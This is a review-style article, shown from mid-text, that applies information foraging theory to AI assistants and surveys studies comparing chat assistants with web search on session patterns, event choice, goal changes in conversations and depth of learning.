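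Bryant gives an example from Pirolli in which a woman runs a small business by email and makes $10 on each order. One junk message in a hundred contains an offer that saves her $10, so a junk message is worth 10 cents on average. Every message takes a minute to read. When she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, orders alone bring in about 4 cents a minute, counting the time between them, so she should read the junk mail too. When she gets one order an hour, orders alone bring in about 16 cents a minute. She should then ignore the junk mail because her time is worth more, even though the value of the junk mail hasn't changed.

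The amount of junk mail makes no difference to either decision. Pirolli and Card point out that whether to include a low-value item depends on its own profitability and the supply of better items, not on how often it turns up.

An assistant that makes useful answers quick to get should have the same effect as the extra orders. Sources once worth opening will drop out of the diet, even though they are no worse. Sources that take a long time to read, such as technical reports and long forum threads, should be among the first to go unless their value makes up for the time. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021) derives a matching result from the patch rule: a forager should spend no time in a patch whose marginal rate never reaches the average for the environment. The theory therefore predicts that people will open fewer sources and leave each one sooner.

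That agrees with a 2025 Pew Research Center finding, cited in *The New Shape of Search* (2026), that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. This is predictable without a theory, since people have less reason to click when the page already contains an answer. The junk-mail result leads to the less obvious prediction that people won't open more sources when an assistant lists ten instead of three, if the extra ones take just as long to check. They should open more if each link goes to the exact passage, because that reduces the time needed to get something from the source.

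### Do people follow the patch rule?

People follow the patch rule only roughly, and they usually leave too late. *Patch leaving in humans* (Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd, 2008) tested the rule with a computer game in which 100 people fished at a series of ponds for 45 minutes and earned €0.20 per fish. Ponds started with 9.7 fish on average, and fish surfaced less often as the pond emptied. Players could move to a fresh pond at any time, but they could not return, and the move took 25 seconds in three of the four groups and 15 seconds in the other.

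Of the 100 players, 96 stayed longer on average than they would have under the best policy. Where every pond held nine or ten fish, players stayed an average of 168 seconds, when 100 would have been best. Where ponds varied widely and moving took 15 seconds, players stayed an average of 170 seconds instead of 47. The four groups caught fish at between 72% and 86% of the best possible rate. They would have done better with a simple rule, such as leaving after a well-chosen length of time without a catch.

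Two of the groups had the same mix of ponds but different travel times, so comparing them tests the prediction that people leave sooner when travel is quicker. The best policy was to leave 18 seconds sooner when moving took 15 seconds instead of 25. Players left 37 seconds sooner, but they varied so much that the difference could have been chance. The result fits the prediction, which is the one that matters most for assistants, but supports it only weakly. A cut from 60 seconds to 5 would be much larger, and its effect should be easier to detect.

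*Fishing for the Right Words* (Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) used word puzzles as patches. Sixty people made German nouns from sets of nine letters and had to wait 25 seconds for each new set. If they had left each set after 70% of the time they spent on it, they would have found words about 10% faster overall. Fifty of the 60 would have improved their own rate. Wilke and colleagues add that almost all studies of animals also find that they leave too late.

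People did better in other experiments. Bryant cites work by Payne, Duggan and Neth, whose participants were sensitive to their rate of gain and tended to switch tasks when it fell below some threshold. These participants could return to a task they had left. Wilke and colleagues say that this changes the problem considerably, partly because an anagram often seems easier after a break. This setup is also closer to using an assistant, since people can return to a chat or a website whenever they like.

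For assistants, the cues people used to decide when to leave may matter more than exactly how long they stayed. In the fishing game, players seemed to respond mainly to how long they had gone without a fish, and then to how long they had waited for the previous one. An assistant answers every message, usually within seconds, so its users don't get a long wait as a cue to leave. They have to judge whether the latest reply added anything, which is harder than noticing that no fish has appeared, and this might make them stay too long.

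It also complicates the prediction that people will stop early. People might stop too soon when an answer looks complete, or keep going too long when replies are pleasant but repetitive. The fishing experiment cannot show which is more common, because its players always knew when they had caught a fish and no pond ever looked finished.

The word puzzles also provide some evidence about scent. After the main task, participants looked briefly at new sets of letters and estimated how many words they would find in each. Their estimates were too low, but higher for sets that contained more words. They probably judged by how common the letters are in German, which correlated with both the estimates (0.65) and the true number of words (0.70). So people can judge a patch quickly from a surface feature, which worked here because the feature was a good guide to quality. Fluency will be a less reliable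 guide if assistants write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right.

### Measuring value when the goal moves

In the fishing game, value was a number of cents. The value of information is much harder to specify when a person's goal is changing. Pirolli and Card recognised this from the start, writing in 1995 that a document's value often changes over time and depends on the larger task that the search is part of, so it is not a property of the document itself. The larger task is usually ill-structured, meaning that people need more information to work out their goals and options. Pirolli and Card's examples include choosing a graduate school and planning for retirement.

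When they applied the theory to Scatter/Gather, a tool that sorts a large collection of documents into clusters for people to browse, they used a simpler measure of value, the number of relevant documents collected. Although the theory allows for goals that change during a search, they measured how long each action took by having four people, themselves included, spend an hour retrieving documents for set topics from a test collection.

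Bryant considers whether the theory could help military intelligence analysts and points out that the value of information is hard to define in their work. Analysts often cannot state their goals clearly, and the goals change as they come to understand the problem.

A changing goal also affects the patch rule, which assumes that gains slow down. The householder had learned most of what the assistant could usefully say about prices when the reply on grants mentioned insulation. They still had nearly everything to learn about insulation, so the gain curve turned upwards again. If they had left as soon as the curve flattened, they would have missed the most useful part of the conversation. Researchers also risk making almost any length of stay look optimal if they redraw the curve afterwards to fit whatever the person turned out to want.

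One way around this is to measure value against the larger task. Pirolli does this in another example that Bryant repeats. If someone visits a price-comparison site and finds a product for $Y that they would otherwise have bought for $X, the visit was worth X − Y, minus the cost of the visit. The householder's larger task was still to heat the house at a reasonable cost after they put off the heat pump. The remark about insulation was therefore worth what they saved by needing a smaller pump, minus the time spent reading about it.

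This works when someone can name a fixed larger task. It works less well for a person reading about the French Revolution out of interest, whose larger task may be no more definite than the search. In such cases, the theory is more useful for predicting whether a change will make people stay longer or leave sooner than for predicting the ideal length of a stay. For example, a researcher can find out whether slower links make people stay longer in a chat without assigning a value to what they read.

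### From foraging to farming

Azzopardi and Roegiest think foraging theory needs more than better measurement. They hypothesise that generative AI is turning people from gatherers of information into growers, and compare the change to the Neolithic Revolution, when hunter-gatherers began to farm. On their account, farmers shape what they grow instead of adapting to what they find, as foragers do.

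The argument is that farmers put their effort into shaping a text instead of moving between sources and making what they find usable, as foragers do. Farmers also get the text in the form they asked for, whereas a forager who finds a technical explanation on a government website, for example, has to accept it as it is.

Farmers can also reuse their work. Someone who has produced a good article on the laws of information retrieval can ask the assistant to write a prompt that would reliably produce a similar one, then adapt that prompt for an article on the laws of human-computer interaction. A forager would have to start again with about as much effort as before. When AI agents search on their own, the farmer can do something else while they work, although Azzopardi and Roegiest accept that returns still diminish.

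Farming can also create things that no source contains. One of their example prompts asks the assistant to reinterpret each of Newton's laws of motion for information retrieval. A forager could find such a reinterpretation only if somebody had already written it.

The strongest version of the argument is that farming lets people improve the gain curve, and the improvement can last. In the patch model, the environment sets the curve and the forager decides only when to leave. A heating adviser might spend 30 minutes developing a prompt that saves 10 minutes on every later report. The adviser recovers the time after three reports and saves time on each one after that. The same half hour would be wasted for a householder who will buy only one heat pump. The patch rule treats the two alike because it compares rates of gain and has no term for how often a person will use what they have built.

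Some predictions follow from farming but not from the patch model. People who expect to repeat a task should spend longer on their first prompts than people who don't, even if they gain little from the early replies. Their later sessions should then be shorter, with results at least as good. People should also keep working with an assistant to improve the text after they stop learning anything new, whereas a forager seeking only information would leave at that point.

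Azzopardi and Roegiest offer the idea as a perspective supported by other researchers' studies of how people use these systems, not as an experimental result. They describe the yield from farming as higher and more predictable than that from foraging, but their own evidence raises a doubt about reuse. They report that two people who enter similar prompts may get dramatically different results, and that six AI systems given the same queries produced broadly similar information in widely varying outputs. A saved prompt is much less useful if the quality of its results varies from one use to the next.

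Azzopardi and Roegiest also say that correcting errors probably takes much more effort than cutting unwanted text, since the user first has to find them. To check a doubtful claim about grants, the householder would have to forage on the government's website. Checking may use up the time saved on travel. They call foraging and farming complementary because people can refine by farming what they found by foraging, and what they farm can lead them to forage. They expect farming to become a dominant way of dealing with information, but they don't claim that it will replace foraging.

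### Does foraging theory already cover it?

Pirolli and Card's information foraging theory also covers people who change their surroundings. In 1995, they compared someone searching a collection to a wolf hunting for prey, and someone who sets up a filter and lets information arrive to a spider that builds a web and waits. The filter takes work to set up in advance, but it can then catch more than one useful item.

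In information foraging theory, enrichment means changing the surroundings. Bryant describes two kinds. People can make a patch easier to reach, for example by saving links to sites they use often, or they can get more from a patch, for example by adding keywords to a query so that more of the results are relevant. A saved prompt is much like a saved link, and an instruction to shorten each entry to three sentences works roughly like extra keywords. The heating adviser's half hour is time spent on enrichment. So the prediction that people will put more effort into a task they expect to repeat distinguishes farming from the simple patch rule, but not from the full theory, which includes enrichment.

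Azzopardi and Roegiest say that foraging and farming both aim to gain as much information as possible for a given effort. Software now also does some of the foraging that people used to do. When an agent searches the web for a farmer, it still has to choose sources and decide when to move on, and *Scent of Knowledge* uses foraging theory to design how an agent does both.

Foraging theory fits the creation of new content less well. Its models describe existing items whose value a person discovers, and even an enriched patch contains only what somebody put there. An assistant's output depends on the request, so the patch has no fixed contents to use up. The theory could still count text written to order as gain, because Pirolli and Card judge information by how much it improves the larger task, and such text can improve a task as much as text found in a library. But if every improvement to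 a task counts as gain, then editing a letter or formatting a table is foraging too, and the theory no longer predicts that people will leave when they run out of new things to read.

It makes sense to use foraging theory for decisions about where to go, what to open and when to stop, and the idea of farming for what people do to a text while they stay. The two lead to different judgments of a person who has found every fact they need and spends another twenty minutes on the wording. In foraging terms, this person has stayed too long, by the measure that Hutchinson and colleagues applied to players who were slow to leave a pond. But if the extra work made the text more useful, the time may have been well spent as farming.

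## What people do with assistants on open-ended tasks

Bates's model and foraging theory both imply that people will use an assistant alongside other sources and move between them. Testing this requires records of the same people's chats, searches and page visits, but most logs cover only one. *The New Shape of Search*, by Michael Iannelli and Alan Ai, combines all three for February 2026. Its data come from volunteers in the United States and Great Britain who let software record their browser activity.

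Iannelli and Ai put each person's prompts, responses, searches and page visits in chronological order and split them into sessions wherever 30 minutes passed without activity. They could see times and website names, but not what anyone wrote or read. They sorted the sessions that included an assistant, usually ChatGPT or Gemini, by when other web activity took place. For comparison, they also sorted the same people's sessions that included searches but no assistant.

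| Other web activity in the session | Sessions with an assistant | Search sessions without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only before | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Only after | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| On both sides, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

These figures are averages of each person's percentages, so heavy users don't dominate them. About two thirds of assistant sessions included other web activity, as Bates would have expected. But assistant sessions were more often self-contained than search sessions, by 13 percentage points among people who had both kinds.

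People also visited web pages more often before using an assistant than afterward, whereas with searches they did so more often afterward. Leaving search pages aside, they visited a web page before their first message to the assistant in 45.5% of sessions and after the last exchange in 38.9%. For searches, the figures were 46.7% before and 60.2% after. The assistant pattern resembles what Azzopardi and Roegiest describe, in which people gather material and then have an assistant work on it.

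However, the logs can't show whether anyone used the earlier pages in the chat. Every page visit counts as web activity, so if someone checks their webmail and then asks ChatGPT for a recipe, the session includes web activity before the assistant. Unrelated browsing also happens around searches, so it doesn't easily explain why the order reverses. But it could make the two-thirds figure much too high as an estimate of how often people use several sources for one task.

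The percentages also depend on the 30-minute rule. When Iannelli and Ai counted every session equally, 37.8% of assistant sessions were self-contained. This share rose to 46.9% with a 15-minute limit and fell to 29.2% with a 60-minute limit, because a longer limit joins more activity into one session. The shares of sessions with web activity only before or only after the assistant hardly changed.

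Differences between countries were larger still. The self-contained share was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Great Britain, so the 34.1% figure can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. The comparison with search is more robust, because assistant sessions were self-contained more often than search sessions in both countries, and again in March 2026.

Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a commercial firm, and do not disclose the size of the panel because they consider it commercially sensitive. Their margin of error on the 34.1% is about 0.6 points, which suggests the panel had thousands of people, but outsiders cannot check this. The software also did not record activity in mobile apps, where people may ask many of their quick questions.

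### When no click follows

Iannelli and Ai do not conclude that people in the self-contained sessions got what they needed, because the absence of a click shows only that the software recorded no other web activity. The person may have been satisfied, given up or continued on their phone. They may also have been doing something that doesn't require a web page, such as rewriting a letter.

Gaps in the records probably account for part of the self-contained share. The share fell from 37.7% to 26.7% when Iannelli and Ai kept only people with recorded browsing on all 28 days of the month. These people may also have different habits, so missing records may not explain the whole drop.

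With every session weighted equally, about 45% of self-contained sessions consisted of one prompt and one response. Some were presumably lookups that the assistant answered correctly. Others may have involved users like the householder who gets an exact price for a heat pump and stops, unaware that insulation matters, and the logs look the same in both cases.

People's later web visits don't settle whether an assistant met their need either. The next visit came within six hours of a self-contained session in 49.5% of cases, but many of those visits must have been about something else. Sessions divided by periods of inactivity can also contain several tasks, or only part of one. Researchers would have to ask the person or examine what they did with the answer.

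### Which tasks people take to chat

The difference between assistant and search sessions might come more from the tasks people bring than from the tools. If people mostly use assistants for writing and search engines for finding shops, their assistant sessions will contain fewer web pages even if the assistant doesn't change how they work.

Iannelli and Ai partly addressed this by comparing sessions within five broad categories: shopping, news, coding, reference and leisure. In every category, people still tended to visit pages before using an assistant and after a search. But the method relied on recognising the websites people visited, so fewer than a quarter of sessions could be categorised. Two people on the same shopping site may also be at very different stages, one learning what to look for and the other ready to buy.

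Shah and White (2024), in *Panmodal Information Interaction*, asked 130 people in the United States which tool they would use for each of six tasks. Most chose search engines to find information and to plan, and chat to understand a subject and to create something. They said they preferred search when they wanted more options or a wider range of sources, and chat when they wanted a direct answer without sifting through results.

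People's choice of tool seems to depend more on what they want from it than on whether the task is open-ended. Planning and learning are both open-ended, but a traveller may want to see forty hotels, while a student may want one clear explanation.

Respondents also described switching tools during a task. Those who started with search were about as likely to move to chat as to stay, while those who started with chat were much less likely to move to search. This agrees with the order in the browser logs, but respondents answered from memory, and the survey is from 2024, when people had less experience with chat.

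More recent studies give a similar picture, but also show that people still use search engines alongside AI. In *Study: Users Prefer GenAI for Exploration and Synthesis*, Brown and Rosala found that people turned to chatbots when they started with vague ideas or needed to combine several sources, and to search engines when accuracy was critical. Search Engine Land reports on research by the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group in which no participant relied on AI for everything, and even heavy users still checked its answers with Google or visited web pages.

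When Gartner (2026) surveyed 377 US consumers in mid-2025, only about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning new information. Shah and White's respondents, however, favoured chat for learning. Both findings can hold if people prefer chat for having something explained but think search is better for discovering what there is to know.

### When researchers choose the tool

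To measure an assistant's effects, researchers have to control who uses it. Allu and Kagan (2026) did this in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* with 362 residents of New York and New Jersey. They asked each participant to find the event that appealed to them most in a catalogue of about 4,000 New York City events from Ticketmaster.

Participants were randomly assigned one of three tools. One group had menus for filtering events by date and type, along with a search box that matched exact text. The second had a chat window that answered typed requests with a short message and a list of events. The third had both. The chat could recommend only events in the catalogue, so all three groups chose from the same events.

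Participants then chose between a ticket to their event and various sums of money up to $50. To give all participants a reason to answer honestly, one in 20 received what they had picked in one randomly selected choice.

| Average result | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 156 | 102 |
| Time spent searching | 2.75 minutes | 3.57 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
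| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Event types searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |

Chat users took the longest and were the least satisfied, both with their event and with the search itself. They also valued their event less than people with both tools did. The $3 gap in value between chat and filters could easily be due to chance. People with both tools did about as well as those with filters alone, with no statistically significant differences. Before the experiment, Allu and Kagan had predicted that people would value events found through chat more than those found with filters, since they can describe things in a sentence that no menu covers, such as a romantic evening.

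The harm was concentrated among people who were exploring, the roughly 35% of participants who said they had started with no particular event in mind. In this group, Allu and Kagan estimate that chat users valued their event about $16 less than filter users did, and about $21 less than people with both tools. They found no significant differences among people who had started with a specific event in mind.

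There are two reasons for caution about that split. Participants described their intentions after the search, so their experience with the tool may have affected their answers. Also, only about 65 people across the three groups (18%) had started with a specific event in mind, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Still, the result fits Marchionini's view that taking turns with a system suits lookup better than exploration.

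#### Menus and blank boxes

Allu and Kagan explain the result partly by what people could see. A menu shows what kinds of event exist, while someone with a blank chat box has to guess. One chat user asked for "food related events", although the catalogue contained only music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chat users tried fewer types of event and made more requests for events that weren't in the catalogue. Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber, because people got a narrow set of results that reflected what they already had in mind.

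White and colleagues describe a newcomer to classical music who would have the same difficulty. Chat lets newcomers use their own words, but that helps only if they have some idea what to ask for.

The other explanation is effort. Typing requests and waiting for replies took up about 37% of the average chat session, compared with 3% for filters. Allu and Kagan think this tired people out and led them to settle for something near the top of the list. Chat users chose one of the first ten events displayed 62.8% of the time, compared with 49% for filter users.

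Participants didn't choose their tool, so the experiment shows that chat caused people to search more narrowly and spend more of their time typing and waiting. It doesn't show that either effect lowered the value of the events they chose. People who tried more types of event valued their choice more, but they may have been keener on going out to begin with.

The group with both tools provides weaker evidence for combining them than it appears to, because about half of its members used only the filters and so had much the same experience as the filter group. The result shows that adding chat did no measurable harm, but it provides little evidence about whether chat helps people who also have filters.

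The experiment also leaves open whether better models would help. Allu and Kagan tried three OpenAI models in the chat group and found no significant differences, but the models only worded the replies. A separate system, the same for all three, chose the events. A more capable assistant might run several searches itself or ask what the person enjoyed last time.

If the menu explanation is right, a much simpler remedy may be to open the chat with a list of the types of event in the catalogue. Comparing that version with the blank box would also test the explanation directly, since people would have to type and wait in both.

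The experiment also raises the possibility that people prefer chat for tasks it handles badly, since Brown and Rosala found that people take vague ideas to chatbots. But a general assistant can suggest possibilities from almost any field, while the one in the experiment could only match requests to a fixed list. The result therefore applies most directly to shops, ticket sellers and others with a catalogue.

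### How often people change direction in a conversation

Browser logs show when people change tools, but not whether their goal has changed. Finding that out requires reading the conversations, which researchers now usually have a language model do. The results depend heavily on the categories they give the model.

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online. Each person brought two everyday tasks and had ten minutes to work on each with an AI model. Participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare each message with the same person's previous one. About 76% of messages after the opening one extended or built on the previous request, 17% were completely new requests, 4% were retries or revisions, and 3% were variations.

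A year earlier, some of the same researchers got very different results from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the follow-up messages. About 55% were new requests, 36% retries with feedback, 7% retries without feedback, and 2% praise.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the people and their tasks. Most WildChat conversations are a single exchange, while the recruited participants had ten minutes set aside for a task and typically exchanged eight messages. The WildChat study also had no category for extending a request, so adding a detail to a question would probably count as retrying with feedback in that study but as building on the request in *ThoughtTrace*. We therefore can't tell from these two studies whether people revised their requests less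 in 2026 than before.

Neither set of categories shows whether a person would still want a perfect answer to their first message. The householder who asks about insulating the loft has changed their goal, but the message follows from the conversation, so a model could well label it an extension. Someone who finishes planning dinner and asks for help with an email has made a new request without changing their mind. The 17% labelled new requests in *ThoughtTrace* could therefore include many people who had simply moved on to another task, and the 76% labelled extensions could include many whose goal had changed.

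The participants' own notes are more useful. Jin, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons people gave for their messages into seven types. One type was changing the objective or redirecting the conversation, and another was greetings and other social remarks. The other five made up about 88% of the reasons, so changes of objective and social remarks together made up at most about 12%.

People seldom said they were changing their goal. Those with ten minutes for a task they chose themselves may have had little time to change it, and people don't always notice when their goal shifts. The notes may also have made participants more consistent. Jin, Li and colleagues warn that people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions than they otherwise would.

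Some conversations cover several topics. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to classify later messages in real conversations, including some from WildChat, and found that 36.4% made sense without anything that came before. When they read 50 conversations themselves, they found three common patterns: questions about a text the user had pasted in, a series of loosely related questions, and one piece of work that the user kept correcting. Goals can change in any of these, but a researcher who treats every loosely related question as a change of goal will greatly overcount the changes.

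Figures for whole conversations are even harder to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, studied 9,830 conversations for *The AI Fluency Index* and found that people iterated and refined in 85.7% of them. But PYMNTS, in *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration*, notes that the sample consisted of multi-turn conversations, so it left out those that ended after one question. People can also refine a text without changing their goal. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, describe people who refine, explore and jointly construct a text with the model, and someone can spend an hour refining a cover letter for the same job.

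### How the predictions hold up

Only the events experiment can show an assistant's effects. In the other studies, people chose when to use an assistant and for what, so the results describe only how people used assistants for those tasks.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People will move between an assistant and other sources | Supported | About two thirds of assistant sessions included other web activity, though some of it may have been unrelated |
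| Taking turns will suit lookup better than exploration | Supported, by one experiment | Chat lowered the value of the chosen event only for people with nothing particular in mind |
| People will build up what they need over many turns | Partly supported | Most follow-ups extended earlier requests, but nobody recorded what people used from each reply |
| Later messages will sometimes contradict earlier ones | Untested | The categories mix contradictions with other kinds of change |
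| Replies will give people new goals | Untested | No study varied the replies and then asked people what they wanted |
| Easier switching will shorten stays | Untested | No study measured stays while varying how long it took to switch |
| People who wait longer for a list will look further through it | Contradicted, weakly | Chat users waited longer but chose from nearer the top |
| People will stop early when an answer looks complete | Untested | The logs don't record why people stopped |

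The prediction about lists comes from the patch rule, with each list of events as a patch and the time spent typing a request and waiting for the reply as travel time. People who spend longer typing and waiting should get more out of each list before asking for another, but chat users appear to have got less.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the chat put the closest matches first while the filters listed events by date, which gave chat users a better reason to stop near the top. But the same pattern appeared among chat users alone, whose lists were all sorted by closeness of match. Each extra minute they spent typing and waiting was associated with a rise of about ten percentage points in the chance of choosing one of the first ten events. Fatigue could explain this, as Allu and Kagan suggest. Or some people may have preferred rewording a request to turning the page, which would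 take more typing and keep them near the top of every list.

Iannelli and Ai counted an average of 5.2 moves between the assistant, search and other pages in assistant sessions, compared with 4.0 moves between search and other pages in search sessions. The typical assistant session was also much longer, at 22 minutes compared with 9, and had one more kind of place to move to, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that assistants make people move around more.

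The limited evidence on when people stop tends to go against the prediction. IT-Online reports that in the Gartner survey, 31% of consumers thought AI summaries made them spend more time searching, while 16% thought they spent less. These are people's impressions of summaries on search pages, which may differ from what they do in a chat. In *ThoughtTrace*, people mostly kept extending the conversation whether or not they liked the last reply, but they were taking part in a study with ten minutes to fill. A better test would present the same information in two replies, one that looks finished and one that mentions what it leaves out, and compare how often people ask about the missing material.

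## What people learn, and how widely they look

Researchers can't tell from chat logs what someone has learned, so they have to test the person. In the field of searching as learning, they treat a search as a way of gaining knowledge and define its outcome as the change in what the person knows. Marchionini used "learn" for one kind of search activity, but people can learn from any search, including a lookup. *The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) proposed a model of the field that covers both the searcher's psychology and the technology.

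A good answer can be a poor result when judged by what people learn from it. A heating engineer learns nothing from an accurate explanation of heat pumps that they already knew, and a householder who only skims it learns very little. The householder might learn more from a mediocre forum thread if they have to work out which of two contributors is right.

### Four outcomes that studies often blend

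Suppose the householder spends an hour researching the subject and ends up with a one-page brief to send to installers. The research could have succeeded in several ways.

| Outcome | What it means for the householder | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A better product | The brief is clear and accurate | Have an installer grade it |
| Remembered facts | They still know the size of the grant next week | Ask them |
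| Deeper understanding | They can tell whether a neighbour's draughty bungalow needs a bigger pump | Give them a new case |
| Awareness of alternatives | They know they could insulate first, or keep the boiler | Ask what else they considered |

An assistant can write an excellent brief for someone who couldn't explain any of it. Another person might know every condition of the grant but never have heard that insulation could come first. Students seem to know that producing work is different from learning. Those interviewed for *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape* (2025) said they chose between Google and ChatGPT partly based on whether they wanted to learn something or produce homework.

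### Does the assistant do the work that teaches?

The argument that assistants harm exploration has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn by comparing sources and combining what they find.
2. An assistant does the comparing and combining for them.
3. So people who use an assistant learn less.

In *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, Orchard and Lodoen (2026) argue that sifting through sources helps people learn to judge relevance and credibility, and that chatbots reduce or remove this work. They add that users get popular or generic information unless they know how to ask for anything else. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) argue that people learn most from searching when it makes them process information actively, and worry that instant answers lead to shallower learning.

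The first premise is true of only some of the work. People who search the web also spend time on pages that repeat each other or assume knowledge they don't have. In *Exploring undercurrents*, Google sent one student from page to page, and each page went straight into the details of a sub-concept without connecting it to the previous one. Every page had a different author, who couldn't know what else the student would read. A connected explanation might well have taught that student more.

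Some evidence suggests that ready-made summaries can help people learn. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which people learned from a video. Those who also had an AI-generated summary or mind map did better on an immediate test than those who had neither. But they had these aids in addition to the video, whereas people often read an assistant's answer instead of the sources.

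As for the second premise, assistants also give people new work. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) found that students' messages to ChatGPT averaged 10.5 words, compared with 5.3 for their Google queries. The students also asked ChatGPT to adjust its answers or build on earlier ones, which they never did with Google. Divekar and colleagues think people put less effort into combining sources and more into noticing and describing gaps in their own knowledge.

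Combining ideas would be useful practice, but writing a long message doesn't always involve it. One student asked ChatGPT to turn everything it had said so far into a single essay. This message is rich by the study's measures, even though the student left the combining to ChatGPT.

People can also split the work between tools. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem or find keywords, then use a search engine to check the facts and revise their answer.

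Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if people did nothing useful with the effort they saved. A householder who understands heat pumps after five minutes instead of thirty has 25 minutes left to ask about insulation. The assistant doesn't prevent them from using the time this way, though they may not do so.

Many tasks also have nothing to do with learning. If the householder only wants to fill in a grant form correctly, they lose little by forgetting the rules afterwards. Without an assistant, people may also not read the sources carefully, or at all. Orchard and Lodoen cite an AI tool that simplified court opinions and helped non-experts understand the rulings. Most of those people would probably never have read a court opinion otherwise.

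The argument is therefore strongest for people who want to understand a subject, would otherwise have compared the sources themselves, and don't use the time they save to learn more.

### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

*Learning by Chatting?* randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google Search. Every day for eight days, participants received a prompt about a subtopic, spent at least ten minutes on it with their tool, and wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. The Google group added "-ai" to each query to remove the AI summary from the results. At the end, participants took a test with nine multiple-choice and four open questions, which ranged from recalling basic concepts to writing a three-day meal plan.

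The Google group scored 12.86 on average and the ChatGPT group 11.62. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which would be substantial if real. But the reported p-value was 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.14.

Dropout is a bigger problem. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but the people who finished with one tool may differ from those who finished with the other.

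The clearest difference was on a question about reading a nutrition label. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group did. The Google group also did better on a question comparing animal and plant protein (57% to 21%). With nine questions to compare, though, one difference of that size could well be chance.

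The diaries suggest that ChatGPT users did worse on labels because they lacked examples. Some complained that they never saw a real label. If that is the cause, an assistant that showed photographs of labels might fix the problem without requiring users to compare sources.

The researchers also counted how many diary entries mentioned various behaviours.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
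|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow query | 32 | 5 |
| Browsing with no specific need in mind | 9 | 62 |
| Filtering information by credibility | 0 | 43 |
| Checking against another source | 3 | 27 |
| Taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 46 | 9 |

They warn, with good reason, that these numbers "should not be interpreted as quantitative measurements". The 98 ChatGPT entries came from only 14 people, so one person's habits could account for seven of them. Diaries record only what people think to mention, and someone who gets a single answer has less reason to write about choosing between sources. The counts do suggest that people compared and checked less with ChatGPT, as one would expect if it hides the cues they normally use. They don't show that this lowered anyone's test score, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

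### Experiments on depth of learning

The largest body of evidence for the harm argument is *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, for which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people researched a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a language model or ordinary Google results, then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that those who used a language model felt they had learned less and wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

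To rule out the possibility that the language model had given people less varied information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Another experiment compared Google's standard results with its AI Overview, so that both groups used the same platform. The pattern held in both experiments.

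The result also held when ChatGPT linked to its sources. About 800 people took part in that experiment, and only around one in four clicked a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected to find similar harm but didn't. They had registered their predictions in advance. They randomly assigned 194 people to use a chatbot or a search engine to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research, and explained their own position in a few sentences. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the explanations for coherence and for the perspectives they mentioned.

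Divekar and colleagues didn't find a loss of depth either. Each of their 20 students used one tool to learn about the internet and the other to learn about the power grid, with up to ten minutes for each topic, and wrote an essay before and after. Two science teachers graded the essays without knowing which tool the student had used.

| Study | What the researchers scored | With AI | With web search |
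|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Advice to a friend | Shorter, more generic | Longer, more original |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | New arguments | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Critical reasoning, out of 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Divekar and colleagues | Accuracy of essay, out of 5 | 4.08 | 3.60 |
| Divekar and colleagues | Depth and breadth of essay | No significant difference | No significant difference |
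| *Learning by Chatting?* | Knowledge test | 11.62 | 12.86 |

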